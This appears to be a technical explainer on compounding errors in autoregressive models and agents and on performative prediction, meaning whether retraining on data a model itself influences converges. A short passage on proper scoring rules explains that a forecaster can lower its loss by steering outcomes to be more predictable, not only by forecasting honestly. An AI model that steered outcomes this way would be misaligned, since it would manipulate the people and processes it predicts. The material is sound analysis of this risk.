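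On Tool Hang, a fixed delay closed only half of the gap, and choosing the delay at random at each step closed most of the rest. Lazzati and colleagues compare the random delay to an ensemble, in which several predictors with different weaknesses partly cancel each other's errors. None of these experiments quantifies how much compounding error contributes, but it looks like a real but partial cause that matters most when demonstrations are scarce.

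### Exposure bias and scheduled sampling

During ordinary training, a language model predicts each token of a human-written text from the human-written tokens before it, but in use it predicts from tokens it wrote itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and the cloned driver has the same problem.

Samy Bengio and colleagues proposed an early remedy, scheduled sampling, in 2015. During training, it replaces some of the human tokens in the context with the model's own predictions, and it replaces more of them as training goes on. Like DAgger, it gradually hands control to the model, but nobody supplies new labels. Suppose the training text is "they flew to New York" and the model predicts "San" instead of "New". The next target is still "York", so the model learns to write "San York", whereas an expert in DAgger would have supplied "Francisco".

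In the handwriting experiment by Ross and colleagues, the old labels were enough because the letter in each image doesn't depend on the program's earlier guesses. But in free text, the right continuation depends on what came before. As Sinha, Arun and colleagues recount in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Ranzato and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning instead, also in 2015. The model writes whole texts and learns from their scores, and these scores can reward it for correcting a mistake.

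### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much more pessimistic case in a 2023 debate, with a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" ("autoregressive" means that the model feeds its output back in as input). Suppose that each token has a probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and that there is no way back. If these errors are independent, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

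$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

With $e = 0.001$, this probability is 90% for 100 tokens, 37% for 1,000 and less than 0.01% for 10,000. The calculation uses the first-slip argument from the quadratic bound, but also assumes that any slip ruins the whole answer.

One objection is that errors cluster. An error rate of 0.001 means an average of one wrong token per 1,000-token answer. If errors were independent, about 37% of answers would have none. But if one answer in 100 contained 100 wrong tokens and the rest contained none, the error rate would be the same and 99% of answers would be free of errors. Clustering is plausible, since some questions are much harder than others and most tokens in a sentence are nearly determined by the tokens before them. The log-loss theorem of Foster and colleagues also implies that the chance of an error anywhere in an answer need not grow with its length,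 at least when the model class contains the expert.

A separate objection is that models can correct their mistakes. If a model writes that 7 × 8 = 54 and two lines later replaces this with 56, the final answer can still be right. We could keep the formula by counting only mistakes that the model never corrects, but then $e$ is no longer the error rate on individual tokens, and it may be far smaller. It may also change as the answer gets longer, so the fact that models make mistakes doesn't imply the exponential decline.

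Even on LeCun's assumptions, a small improvement in accuracy per step lets a model complete much longer tasks. Sinha and colleagues solve the formula for the length at which success falls to 50%, which is $\ln 0.5 / \ln(1-e)$. This gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, 693 at 99.9% and 6,931 at 99.99%. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 with reasoning added up 2,176 numbers in a single answer with at least 80% accuracy. If errors were independent and any one of them ruined the answer, that would require an error rate of about one in 10,000 per step.

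### Mistakes left in the context

Errors may also cluster because one mistake makes the next more likely. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The model gets a dictionary that assigns five-letter words numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, it receives one word and has to add that word's number to a running total.

All but the smallest of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, this would have taken 69 turns, so its accuracy must have fallen. For this measure, a turn counts as correct if the model adds the new number correctly, even if the old total was already wrong.

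The longer context alone might have caused the decline. To separate the effect of length from that of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower than at the start, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Because they set the errors themselves, hard questions can't explain this result, as they could if the researchers had only compared good and bad runs.

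Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks, but they were no less affected by earlier errors. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with over 200 billion parameters, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when given an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as errors were added to it. This may be because models are trained to predict likely continuations of text, and a record full of mistakes is likely to continue with more mistakes.

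The Qwen3 models didn't show the effect with "thinking" switched on, and their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, and the setup deleted the reasoning from earlier turns. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this, or reinforcement learning that rewards correct results, may be the cause. With thinking off, asking models to check their work didn't fully solve the problem, but deleting the history reduced it. Deletion only works if the task doesn't depend on the deleted material.

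A wrong value can also persist without making the model worse at the task. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, number a long series of records as it processed them. The model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's history by ten. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting correctly from the wrong number and never returned to the right one. When each later message began with the last correct count, all 20 runs recovered within two steps. An outside program supplied that count, so the experiment shows that good external records help, but it doesn't show that a model could produce them.

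The size of the model may matter more in other tasks. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave small code-writing models up to eight further attempts at programming problems. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse when they saw their own failed program than when they started afresh. Seeing successful solutions to other problems, which lengthened the context by a similar amount, did not hurt their performance. The disadvantage disappeared at 7 billion parameters. A failed program also contains useful clues, which larger models may be better able to use, whereas an old wrong total in the addition task is no help.

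### Errors and recovery in agent runs

Unlike models doing the addition task, agents that write software or operate computers get feedback from their surroundings. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs by agents built on Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other models. For software and computer-use tasks, human-verified labels mark each step as correct or incorrect.

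| | Software engineering | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

If these rates depended only on the previous step, about 4.8% of steps in long software runs and about 11% in computer use would be wrong. Errors would come in bursts averaging about two steps, and the error rate would level off instead of rising throughout the run. But an agent can take a correct step after a wrong one without having repaired the damage, so the last row matters more.

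That row also shows how much LeCun's formula can underestimate success. At a 3% error rate per step, the formula gives a 43% chance of no mistake in 28 steps, the average length of the software runs. If agents still solve the task in 72% of the runs with a mistake, they succeed in about 84% of all runs. This is a rough illustration, because some runs fail without any single identifiable mistake.

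The difference between the two kinds of task seems to come from feedback. Software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases, but a failing test or an error message often led them to fix it anyway. Computer-use agents usually acknowledged the mistake but still failed to repair it. The recoverability $u$ in the DAgger bound describes the same effect, since the harm from a mistake depends on what the environment allows afterwards.

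These results are observational, unlike those from the experiment with artificial histories. A hard task produces many errors in a row even if none causes the next, so the jump from 3% to 40% overstates the effect of the mistake itself. Long tasks also fail for reasons other than accumulated slips. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026), which covers more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude 4, found that bad plans and forgotten information made up a growing share of failures as tasks got longer.

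Better models may not correct themselves more reliably. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of such agents, discusses a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which they are worse at finding without outside help. In *ReflectPO* (2026), agents built on Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark and 96% on another, and often failed to recover unaided.

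### On-policy distillation

DAgger's remedy was to collect the expert's answers in situations the learner had reached. For a language model, a stronger model can play the expert. In ordinary distillation, a student model copies text that the teacher wrote, which is behavioral cloning. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher grades every token of it. A common version minimizes

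$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\sum_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t \mid y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid y_{<t})}\right],$$

where $\pi$ is the student, $y$ is a text it has written and $y_{<t}$ is the part before token $t$. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher would have given it 0.01, that token adds $\ln 60 \approx 4.1$ to the loss. If both gave it 0.6, it adds nothing. After "they flew to San", the teacher's probabilities favor "Francisco", which is the label that scheduled sampling lacked.

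The texts come from the student's own distribution, so this is a version of $L(\pi \mid \pi)$ with the teacher as expert. Unlike DAgger, the method usually discards old texts after each update. It also differs from retraining a model on its own writing as if people had written it, because the training target is the teacher's judgment of the text.

The teacher's labels take less work to collect than DAgger's, because the teacher can grade all the tokens of a finished text in one pass, whereas a human driver has to label every moment of a drive. They are also more detailed than the single score per answer that reinforcement learning often uses. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which Alibaba's Qwen team published in 2025, compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning for an 8-billion-parameter model that had already learned from teacher-written text. The model started at 55.0% on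 the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800. These figures leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and reinforcement learning doesn't need a teacher.

On-policy distillation needs a teacher that assigns good probabilities to the next token even when the preceding text contains the student's mistakes. The self-conditioning results are a reason to doubt that it always will, since a teacher given a page of mistakes may itself assign too much probability to another one. In the addition experiment by Sriraman and colleagues, standard on-policy distillation failed with an error-prone teacher and was slower than plain cloning with a clean one, so the advantage in the Qwen comparison shouldn't be taken as a general rule.

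## When does retraining on self-influenced data settle down?

So far, the feedback has come from a policy's own actions within a single run. A published forecast can also change its data, because people react to it. The usual remedy is to retrain on the new data. Does repeated retraining ever produce a forecast that stays right? Economists and sociologists asked a version of this question long before machine learning.

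### Can a public forecast come true?

According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would cause economic activity that changed the outcome. In a 1948 essay, the sociologist Robert Merton described the self-fulfilling prophecy, a false belief that makes itself true. One of his examples was a sound bank that fails because depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent and withdraw their money.

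Two papers from 1954 answered Morgenstern. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections, where voters may rally to the leader in the polls or to the underdog. Let $R(p)$ be the outcome that follows a public forecast $p$, both on a scale from 0 to 1. The forecast comes true if $R(p) = p$, and such a forecast always exists if $R$ is continuous, meaning it has no jumps. At $p = 0$ the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and at $p = 1$ it can't be higher, so the two must be equal at some $p$ from 0 to 1.

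Suppose a candidate who is forecast to win a share $p$ of the vote actually wins $R(p) = 0.8 - 0.4p$, because some supporters stay home when the race looks won. A forecast of 60% then leads to a result of 56%, but a forecast of about 57.1% matches the result.

In the concert example, $R$ jumps at 30 minutes. Any lower forecast leads to a travel time of 50 minutes and any higher one to 10, so none of these forecasts can come true. Now suppose drivers' tastes differ. Everyone takes the country road at a forecast of 20 minutes or less, nobody does at 40 or more, and the share who take it falls evenly in between. In that range, a forecast of $f$ minutes leads to a travel time of $90 - 2f$, so a forecast of 30 comes true, with 50 cars on the road.

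The argument proves that a correct forecast exists, but not that a forecaster will find it by trial and error. If the app starts at 29 minutes and always publishes the latest travel time, its next forecasts are 32, 26, 38, 14 and 50, after which they alternate between 10 and 50.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer model of markets under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it draws on a very narrow class of data. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) is more optimistic, concluding that accurate prediction is always possible and computationally efficient, no matter how the predictions influence the data. It builds on outcome indistinguishability, a standard under which predictions are good if a chosen set of statistical tests can't distinguish the predicted outcomes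 from the real ones.

### The framework of 2020

Perdomo and colleagues brought the question into machine learning. The economists had considered one forecast and one outcome, but a machine-learning model makes a separate prediction for each person, and people may change their features as well as their outcomes. The model may also be too simple to predict well even if nobody reacted to its predictions.

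Let $\theta$ stand for the model's parameters. Perdomo and colleagues call the rule that assigns an induced distribution $D(\theta)$ to each $\theta$ the *distribution map*, and they call the loss after deployment, $L(\theta \mid \theta)$, the *performative risk*. They define two kinds of good model:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta \mid \theta_{\text{stable}}), \qquad \theta_{\text{opt}} = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta \mid \theta).$$

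A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of any candidate on the data that the stable model induces. The performative optimum has the lowest risk when each candidate is evaluated on the data it induces itself, which is called its performative risk. The optimum can therefore never have a higher performative risk than a stable model, but it may have a lower one.

Repeated retraining starts from some model $\theta_0$ and fits each new model to the data its predecessor induced:

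$$\theta_{t+1} = G(\theta_t) = \arg\min_{\theta} L(\theta \mid \theta_t).$$

A stable model is one that $G$ leaves unchanged. Its owner can check whether it is stable by collecting current data, retraining and seeing whether the result differs. There is no comparable test for whether a model is optimal, because data from one model generally doesn't show how people would respond to another. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data never contradicts the model even if a much better one exists.

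### A coin that responds to predictions

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin has a mark $x$, either $+1$ or $-1$, and the model predicts that it will land heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \theta x$. The true probability also depends on the prediction:

$$P(\text{heads}) = \tfrac12 + \mu x + \kappa\theta x.$$

The loss is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. With $\mu = 0.2$ and $\kappa = 0.2$, a coin marked $+1$ lands heads 70% of the time if the model predicts 50%. Raising the prediction by one percentage point raises the true chance of heads by 0.2 percentage points.

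Suppose retraining starts from $\theta = 0$, which predicts 50% for every coin. The coins marked $+1$ land heads 70% of the time, so the retrained model has $\theta = 0.2$. Its prediction of 70% raises the true chance to 74%, so the next model has $\theta = 0.24$. The next two values are 0.248 and 0.2496, and the sequence approaches the stable value $\mu/(1-\kappa) = 0.25$, where the model's prediction of 75% matches how often these coins land heads.

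The performative risk is

$$L(\theta \mid \theta) = \tfrac14 - 2\mu\theta + (1-2\kappa)\theta^2,$$

which is lowest at $\mu/(1-2\kappa) = 0.333$, not at 0.25. The expected squared loss is the sum of the coin's own randomness, $p(1-p)$ for a true chance $p$, and the squared error of the predicted probability. For a coin marked $+1$ (the other kind is a mirror image), the two models compare as follows:

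| | Stable model | Optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| $\theta$ | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Predicted chance of heads | 75% | 83.3% |
| True chance of heads | 75% | 76.7% |
| Randomness of the coin | 0.1875 | 0.1789 |
| Squared error of the predicted chance | 0 | 0.0044 |
| Performative risk | 0.1875 | 0.1833 |

The optimal model overstates its prediction, which makes it less accurate about the coin's true chance but also pushes the coin further from 50%. Outcomes are hardest to predict at 50%, so the push lowers the model's loss, and by more than the inaccuracy raises it. On the stable model's data, the optimal model's loss would be 0.0069 higher than the stable model's (learning), but changing the data then lowers its loss by 0.0111 (steering).

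If a higher prediction lowered the true chance, with $-0.2$ in place of $+0.2$, the optimal model would understate that chance. The stable prediction would be 66.7%, while the optimal one would be 64.3% and lead to a true chance of 67.1%. Again, the optimal prediction is less accurate than the stable one but moves the true chance further from 50%.

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities earn the best expected score if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. A reader commenting on the post *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* explains that this guarantee fails when forecasters can affect the outcome, because they gain from making the outcome more predictable as well as from being more accurate, and the rule accounts only for accuracy. Whether a learner would come to exploit this depends on its training.

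### Why retraining can converge

In the coin example, the distance from the stable value shrinks to a fifth each round, from 0.25 to 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002. Perdomo and colleagues proved that something similar happens whenever three conditions hold.

- **Sensitivity.** Changing the parameters by one unit moves the data by at most $\kappa$. They measure this with the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into another, where work is the amount of probability times the distance it travels.
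- **Smoothness.** Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most $\beta$. The slope here is the gradient, which describes how the loss changes as the parameters change. It must also change by at most $\beta$ per unit of the parameters.
- **Strong convexity.** The loss curves upward everywhere with a curvature of at least $\gamma$.

The theorem is that for any two models $\theta$ and $\phi$,

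$$\|G(\theta) - G(\phi)\| \;\le\; \frac{\kappa\beta}{\gamma}\,\|\theta - \phi\|.$$

If $\kappa\beta/\gamma$ is below 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point, and each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most $\kappa\beta/\gamma$. The proof compares what happens to two models after one round of retraining.

1. $G(\phi)$ minimizes the loss on $D(\phi)$, so the average slope at $G(\phi)$ on that data is zero. (If the minimum is at the edge of the allowed range, the argument takes slightly longer.)
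2. On the other dataset, $D(\theta)$, the slope is zero at $G(\theta)$. Because the curvature is at least $\gamma$, the slope at $G(\phi)$ must be at least $\gamma\,\|G(\theta)-G(\phi)\|$.
3. So at the single point $G(\phi)$, switching from $D(\phi)$ to $D(\theta)$ changes the slope from zero to at least that amount. But the two datasets are at most $\kappa\,\|\theta-\phi\|$ apart, and each unit of movement in the data changes the slope by at most $\beta$. The change is therefore at most $\beta\kappa\,\|\theta-\phi\|$.
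4. Hence $\gamma\,\|G(\theta)-G(\phi)\| \le \beta\kappa\,\|\theta-\phi\|$, and dividing by $\gamma$ gives the theorem.

If the factor is below 1, each change to the model is at most that factor times the previous one, so the sequence settles. There can't be two stable models, because retraining would have to bring them closer together while leaving both unchanged.

For squared error in the coin and concert examples, $\beta = \gamma$, so the factor is $\kappa$, which is 0.2 for the coin and 2 for the concert. This is why the app's forecasts swung more and more widely. If drivers' tastes varied more, so that the share on the country road fell linearly from 100% at a forecast of 0 minutes to 0% at 60, the travel time would be $50 - \tfrac23 f$. The factor would then be 2/3, and forecasts starting from 14 minutes would go to 40.7, 22.9, 34.7 and 26.8, converging to 30.

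Convergence can still be slow. Reducing the distance to 1% of its initial value takes 3 rounds with a factor of 0.2, but 44 with a factor of 0.9. For a bank that retrains every three months, 44 rounds take 11 years. A better proof couldn't guarantee faster convergence, because *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) constructs a problem on which retraining converges no faster than the theorem guarantees.

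They also proposed training on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest. In the early rounds of a credit-scoring simulation, mixing the two most recent datasets nearly halved the shift in loss after each deployment. Adding older datasets helped further, but by less each time. However, Khorsandi and colleagues also proved that on some problems no mixture of past datasets can reduce the factor below half of $\kappa\beta/\gamma$.

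Old data helps when retraining overshoots, as it does in the concert example. With the factor of 2/3 and an equal mix of the last two datasets, the fourth new forecast is 0.8 minutes from the stable value, compared with 3.2 minutes for ordinary retraining. But predictions for the coin approach the stable value from one side, so older data only slows them down. After four rounds, $\theta$ would be 0.2462 with the mix and 0.2496 without it.

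### What goes wrong without the conditions

Perdomo and colleagues give a counterexample for each condition. If the distribution map can jump, there may be no stable model. Suppose the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½, and 1 whenever it is lower. Retraining with squared error then alternates between predicting 0 and 1 forever. The optimum is to predict ½ every time, which is always wrong by ½.

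Even limited influence can prevent convergence if it is strong enough. Suppose the outcome is $1 + \kappa\theta$ when the model predicts $\theta$. With $\kappa = 1$, each retrained prediction is one unit higher than the last, and there is no stable value. With $\kappa = 2$, the value $-1$ is stable, but retraining from 0 gives 1, 3, 7 and 15, moving further from $-1$ each time.

Ordinary convexity isn't enough either, however weak the influence. Let the loss be $\beta y\theta$, with $\theta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and let the outcome be $y = \kappa\theta$, where $\beta$ and $\kappa$ are positive. If $\theta$ is positive, so is $y$, and the loss on that data is lowest at $\theta = -1$. Deploying that model makes $y$ negative, so the next retraining picks $\theta = 1$, and the model keeps jumping between the two ends of the range. This happens because a straight-line loss has no curvature, so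 a tiny change in the data can move its minimum from one end to the other.

A sharp corner in the loss can have a similar effect, even when the loss is strongly convex, because a small shift in the data can change the slope abruptly. In Perdomo and colleagues' example, the loss has a large term that is flat once $y\theta$ falls below $-1$, plus a mild pull towards $\theta = 1$. With $y = \kappa\theta$ and $\kappa = 0.1$, retraining alternates between 2 and $-5$.

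These examples show that retraining can fail when the conditions don't hold, but they don't show that it always will. A stable model exists under much weaker conditions than convergence requires. It is enough for the loss to be continuous and convex, the parameters to have a bounded range and the sensitivity to be finite. As with the forecasts of the 1950s, the existence of a stable model doesn't mean that retraining will find it.

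If the missing condition is strong convexity, a penalty on large parameters can supply it. In the straight-line example, adding $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\theta^2$ to the loss makes the retrained model $-(\beta\kappa/\alpha)\,\theta$, so repeated retraining shrinks the parameter towards zero if $\alpha$ exceeds $\beta\kappa$. The penalty also changes which model minimizes the loss, so it shouldn't be larger than necessary. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if $\kappa < 1$ and the parameters have a bounded range, a suitable penalty makes retraining converge to a model whose performative risk exceeds the minimum by an amount on the order of $\sqrt{\kappa}/(1-\kappa)$.

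A neural network's loss is not a convex function of its parameters, so neural networks don't meet the convexity condition. In *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023) instead use convexity in the prediction, which squared error satisfies strongly even for a neural network. They assume that two models with the same predictions induce the same data, which is plausible because a borrower responds to the bank's decision, not to the weights in its network. Retraining then converges to a single set of stable predictions if the slope of the loss is bounded and the model's influence on the data is weak enough. Under the same conditions, retraining gets close to stable predictions if the set of available models doesn't include their averages.

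In return, Mofakhami and colleagues make stricter assumptions about how the data change. They measure the change with the chi-squared divergence, which is infinite if one model leads to cases that could never arise under another. They also limit how much more or less common any kind of case can become. These assumptions can hold when a model only changes how often existing cases occur, but not when it creates entirely new ones.

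### How far the stable model is from the best one

Suppose that moving a data point by one unit changes the loss by at most $L_z$. Perdomo and colleagues proved that every stable model is then close to every performative optimum:

$$\|\theta_{\text{opt}} - \theta_{\text{stable}}\| \;\le\; \frac{2L_z\kappa}{\gamma}.$$

Let $d$ be the distance between the stable and optimal models. The stable model has the lowest loss on its own data, so by strong convexity the optimal model's loss on that data is higher by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2$. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so switching from the stable model's data to its own must lower its loss by at least this much. The two models' data are at most $\kappa d$ apart, so the switch can lower the loss by at most $L_z\kappa d$. Therefore $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}d^2 \le L_z\kappa d$, which gives the bound.

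In the coin example, turning tails into heads changes the optimal model's loss by at most 2/3, and $\gamma = 2$. The bound is then 0.133, and the actual distance is 0.083. The bound grows in proportion to $\kappa$, so it guarantees a small distance only when the model's influence on its data is weak.

### Applicants who adapt to the model

In *strategic classification*, people change their features to get a better prediction. Perdomo and colleagues treat it as a special case of their framework. The bank publishes a model, and each applicant with features $x$ then chooses the new features $x'$ that maximize the benefit minus the cost of the change:

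$$x' = \arg\max_{x'}\big[u(x', \theta) - c(x', x)\big].$$

Economists call the bank's best strategy in such a game a Stackelberg equilibrium, after the model of markets in which one firm moves before its rivals. It is the same as the performative optimum, because the bank chooses the model that does best after applicants have responded to it. A bank that simply retrains fits each new model to the way applicants responded to the previous one, without anticipating how they will respond to the new one.

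Perdomo and colleagues assumed in their experiment that each applicant changes their features from $x$ to $x'$ to minimize their predicted risk of default plus a penalty of $\|x'-x\|^2/(2\kappa)$ for the change. The applicant then shifts each changeable feature by $-\kappa$ times its weight in the model. If the model gives the number of open credit lines a weight of 0.5 and $\kappa = 0.1$, every applicant lowers that number by 0.05 standard deviations. If two models differ by one unit, the features each applicant chooses under them differ by at most $\kappa$, so the sensitivity of the data is at most $\kappa$.

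The simulation started with 18,357 real credit records, each with ten features. Applicants could change three of the features: how much of their available credit they used, how many credit lines they had open and how many real-estate loans they had. The changes did not affect whether an applicant defaulted. The bank used logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty to make the loss strongly convex.

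Retraining converged within a few rounds when $\kappa$ was small and diverged when $\kappa$ was large. With two features, retraining ended close to the optimum at a small $\kappa$ and oscillated at a large one. The convergence theorem covered only the smallest value tested, $\kappa = 0.01$, because for the loss used it requires $\kappa$ to be below about 0.02.

They also tested taking a single gradient descent step on the current data before each deployment, which needs less computation than retraining fully. This method converged more slowly but also settled when $\kappa$ was small. None of the tested values met the condition of their theorem for this method, so that condition is stricter than necessary here.

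The experiment confirms the pattern that the theory predicts but provides little evidence about real banks. The researchers specified how applicants respond, and they chose a response that satisfies the sensitivity condition. This response also requires every applicant to know the model's exact weights, which Kehrenberg and colleagues consider unrealistic in most settings because institutions usually keep their models private. Researchers would have to measure how strongly people respond to real predictors.

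### Limited data and slow responses

The theorem assumes that the bank sees the whole induced distribution in each round, but a real bank sees only a sample. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, with large enough samples, retraining still brings the model within a distance $\delta$ of the stable model and keeps it there, provided that $\kappa\beta/\gamma$ is below ½. Each round brings the model closer despite the sampling noise until it is within $\delta$. After that, the noise may stop further progress but is too small to push the model back out.

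The sample size that guarantees this grows like $1/(\kappa\delta)^m$, where $m$ is the number of values recorded for each person. The credit data has ten features and an outcome, so $m = 11$, and halving $\delta$ would take about 2,000 times as much data. This is a worst case for learning the whole distribution, and simple models need much less data. Retraining the coin model, for example, only requires estimating how often each kind of coin lands heads.

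A bank may also want to update its model before it has collected a full sample. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe methods by Mendler-Dünner and others that update the model after every data point. One version deploys each update immediately, and another deploys the model only after a batch of updates. Both converge to a stable model under conditions similar to those of the original theorem.

People may also take time to respond. Traffic may settle within hours of a new forecast, but borrowers can take years to learn how a credit model works and change their finances. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2022), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj therefore let the new data depend on the previous data as well as on the current model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues present it, a simple case is

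$$Q_t = \lambda\,Q_{t-1} + (1-\lambda)\,D(\theta_t),$$

where $Q_t$ is the data in round $t$ and $\lambda$ is the share of people who haven't yet responded to the latest model. If the same model stays in place, $Q_t$ approaches $D(\theta)$. Stability then applies to a pair, a model and a dataset, in which people have stopped adapting and retraining returns the same model. Brown and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique pair of this kind if the loss meets the original conditions and the new data is not too sensitive to the model or to the previous data.

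A slow response delays convergence in the coin example. If half the population responds in each round, $\theta$ goes from 0.2 to 0.22, then 0.232, then 0.239. It approaches the same stable value, but the remaining distance shrinks by 40% per round instead of 80%. An engineer who compares successive models might conclude that the model has almost settled when most of the response is still to come.

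In the concert example, a slow response helps because drivers who stick to their old route damp the swings. In the version where retraining ended up alternating between 10 and 50 minutes, suppose only half the drivers reconsider their route after each new forecast. If the process starts from 14 minutes with ten cars on the country road, the next forecasts are 32, 29 and 30.5 minutes, and they converge to 30.

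Even when retraining converges, it may take too long to be practical. Each round of the original procedure assumes that people have finished responding, so a single round could take a bank years. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution for a bank that has to learn from real borrowers how they respond. If the bank had a reliable simulation, it could retrain there and deploy the final model immediately. But that model would suit borrowers who had already adapted to it, so the bank might need a series of intermediate models while borrowers adapted.

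## What happens when a model's influence on its data is strong?

The convergence theorem for retraining requires that the model's influence on its data is weak and changes smoothly. When the influence is stronger, a stable model can be very hard to find, and if small changes to the model can cause abrupt changes in the data, a stable model may not exist.

### A response with no stable model

In the earlier example with a jump, suppose the outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most ½ and 0 if it is higher. Retraining replaces each prediction with the outcome it produces, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever and none is stable.

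Jumps like this can arise whenever people act on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. A tiny change in the prediction can then decide whether a student gets help.

### Stable models that are hard to find

Without jumps, a stable model exists under mild conditions, however strong the influence. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that finding one is PPAD-complete once $\kappa\beta/\gamma$ passes 1. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. A problem in the class is PPAD-complete if an efficient method for it would also solve every other problem in the class efficiently, and nobody knows such a method.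 The best-known example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone.

The core of the proof is short. Let $T$ be any continuous function that maps allowed parameters to allowed parameters, and suppose that deploying $\theta$ leads to the outcome

$$g(\theta) = (1-w)\,\theta + w\,T(\theta).$$

With squared error, retraining returns $g(\theta)$, which equals $\theta$ exactly when $T(\theta) = \theta$. So any method for finding stable models also finds fixed points of $T$, a problem that is PPAD-complete in general. If the weight $w$ is small, the outcome follows the model almost one for one, and $\kappa\beta/\gamma$ is barely above 1. But a small $w$ also shrinks the gap between $\theta$ and $g(\theta)$, so the search has to be more accurate. In one version of the theorem, finding a model that is stable to within 0.0001 is already hard when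 $\kappa\beta/\gamma$ is about 1.007.

The difficulty comes from having many parameters. In the concert example with a factor of 2, a forecast of 29 minutes leads to a travel time of 32, and a forecast of 31 leads to 28. The stable forecast therefore lies in between, and a few more trials would find it. With many parameters, no such test shows whether to go up or down. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that in the worst case any method needs exponentially many rounds of retraining.

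The problem stays hard even if the data responds linearly to the model, as long as the parameters have limits. Without limits, a linear response gives a system of linear equations, which is easy to solve. These results describe worst cases and don't show how often real populations respond in ways that make the problem hard.

### Random mixtures of models

A stable solution is much easier to find if the model's owner can choose at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable to within some margin if, on the data the mixture induces, no single model's average loss is lower than the mixture's by more than that margin. Farina and Perdomo proved that any no-regret learner produces such a mixture, however the data change in response to the model. Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_N$ be the models the learner deploys, and let $z_i$ be a data point that arises while $\theta_i$ is in use.

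1. The no-regret guarantee applies to the losses on the observed points. For any fixed model $\theta'$, the average of $\ell(z_i; \theta_i)$ is at most the average of $\ell(z_i; \theta')$ plus $\rho_N$.
2. Each $z_i$ is a fair draw from $D(\theta_i)$, whatever happened in earlier rounds. The gaps between observed and expected losses therefore average out to zero. (In the language of probability, their running total is a martingale.)
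3. Replacing observed losses with expected ones gives, on average over the draws,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta_i \mid \theta_i) \;\le\; \min_{\theta'}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\theta' \mid \theta_i) + \rho_N.$$

This is the definition of a mixture that is stable to within $\rho_N$. The proof requires a bounded loss but makes no assumption about how the data depends on the model, so the result holds even if a small change in the model causes an abrupt change in the data.

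In the example without a stable model, an even mix of the predictions 0.50 and 0.51 is stable to within about 0.005. The prediction 0.50 leads to an outcome of 1 and a loss of 0.25, and 0.51 leads to an outcome of 0 and a loss of 0.2601, so the average loss is about 0.255. Half of the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, so the best single prediction on this data is 0.5, with a loss of 0.25, which is about 0.005 lower than the mixture's average loss.

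Yet the mixture predicts each outcome poorly, with an error of about a half every time. Anyone who knew which of the two predictions was in use could predict the outcome exactly. The mixture still counts as stable because the definition of stability compares it only with fixed models.

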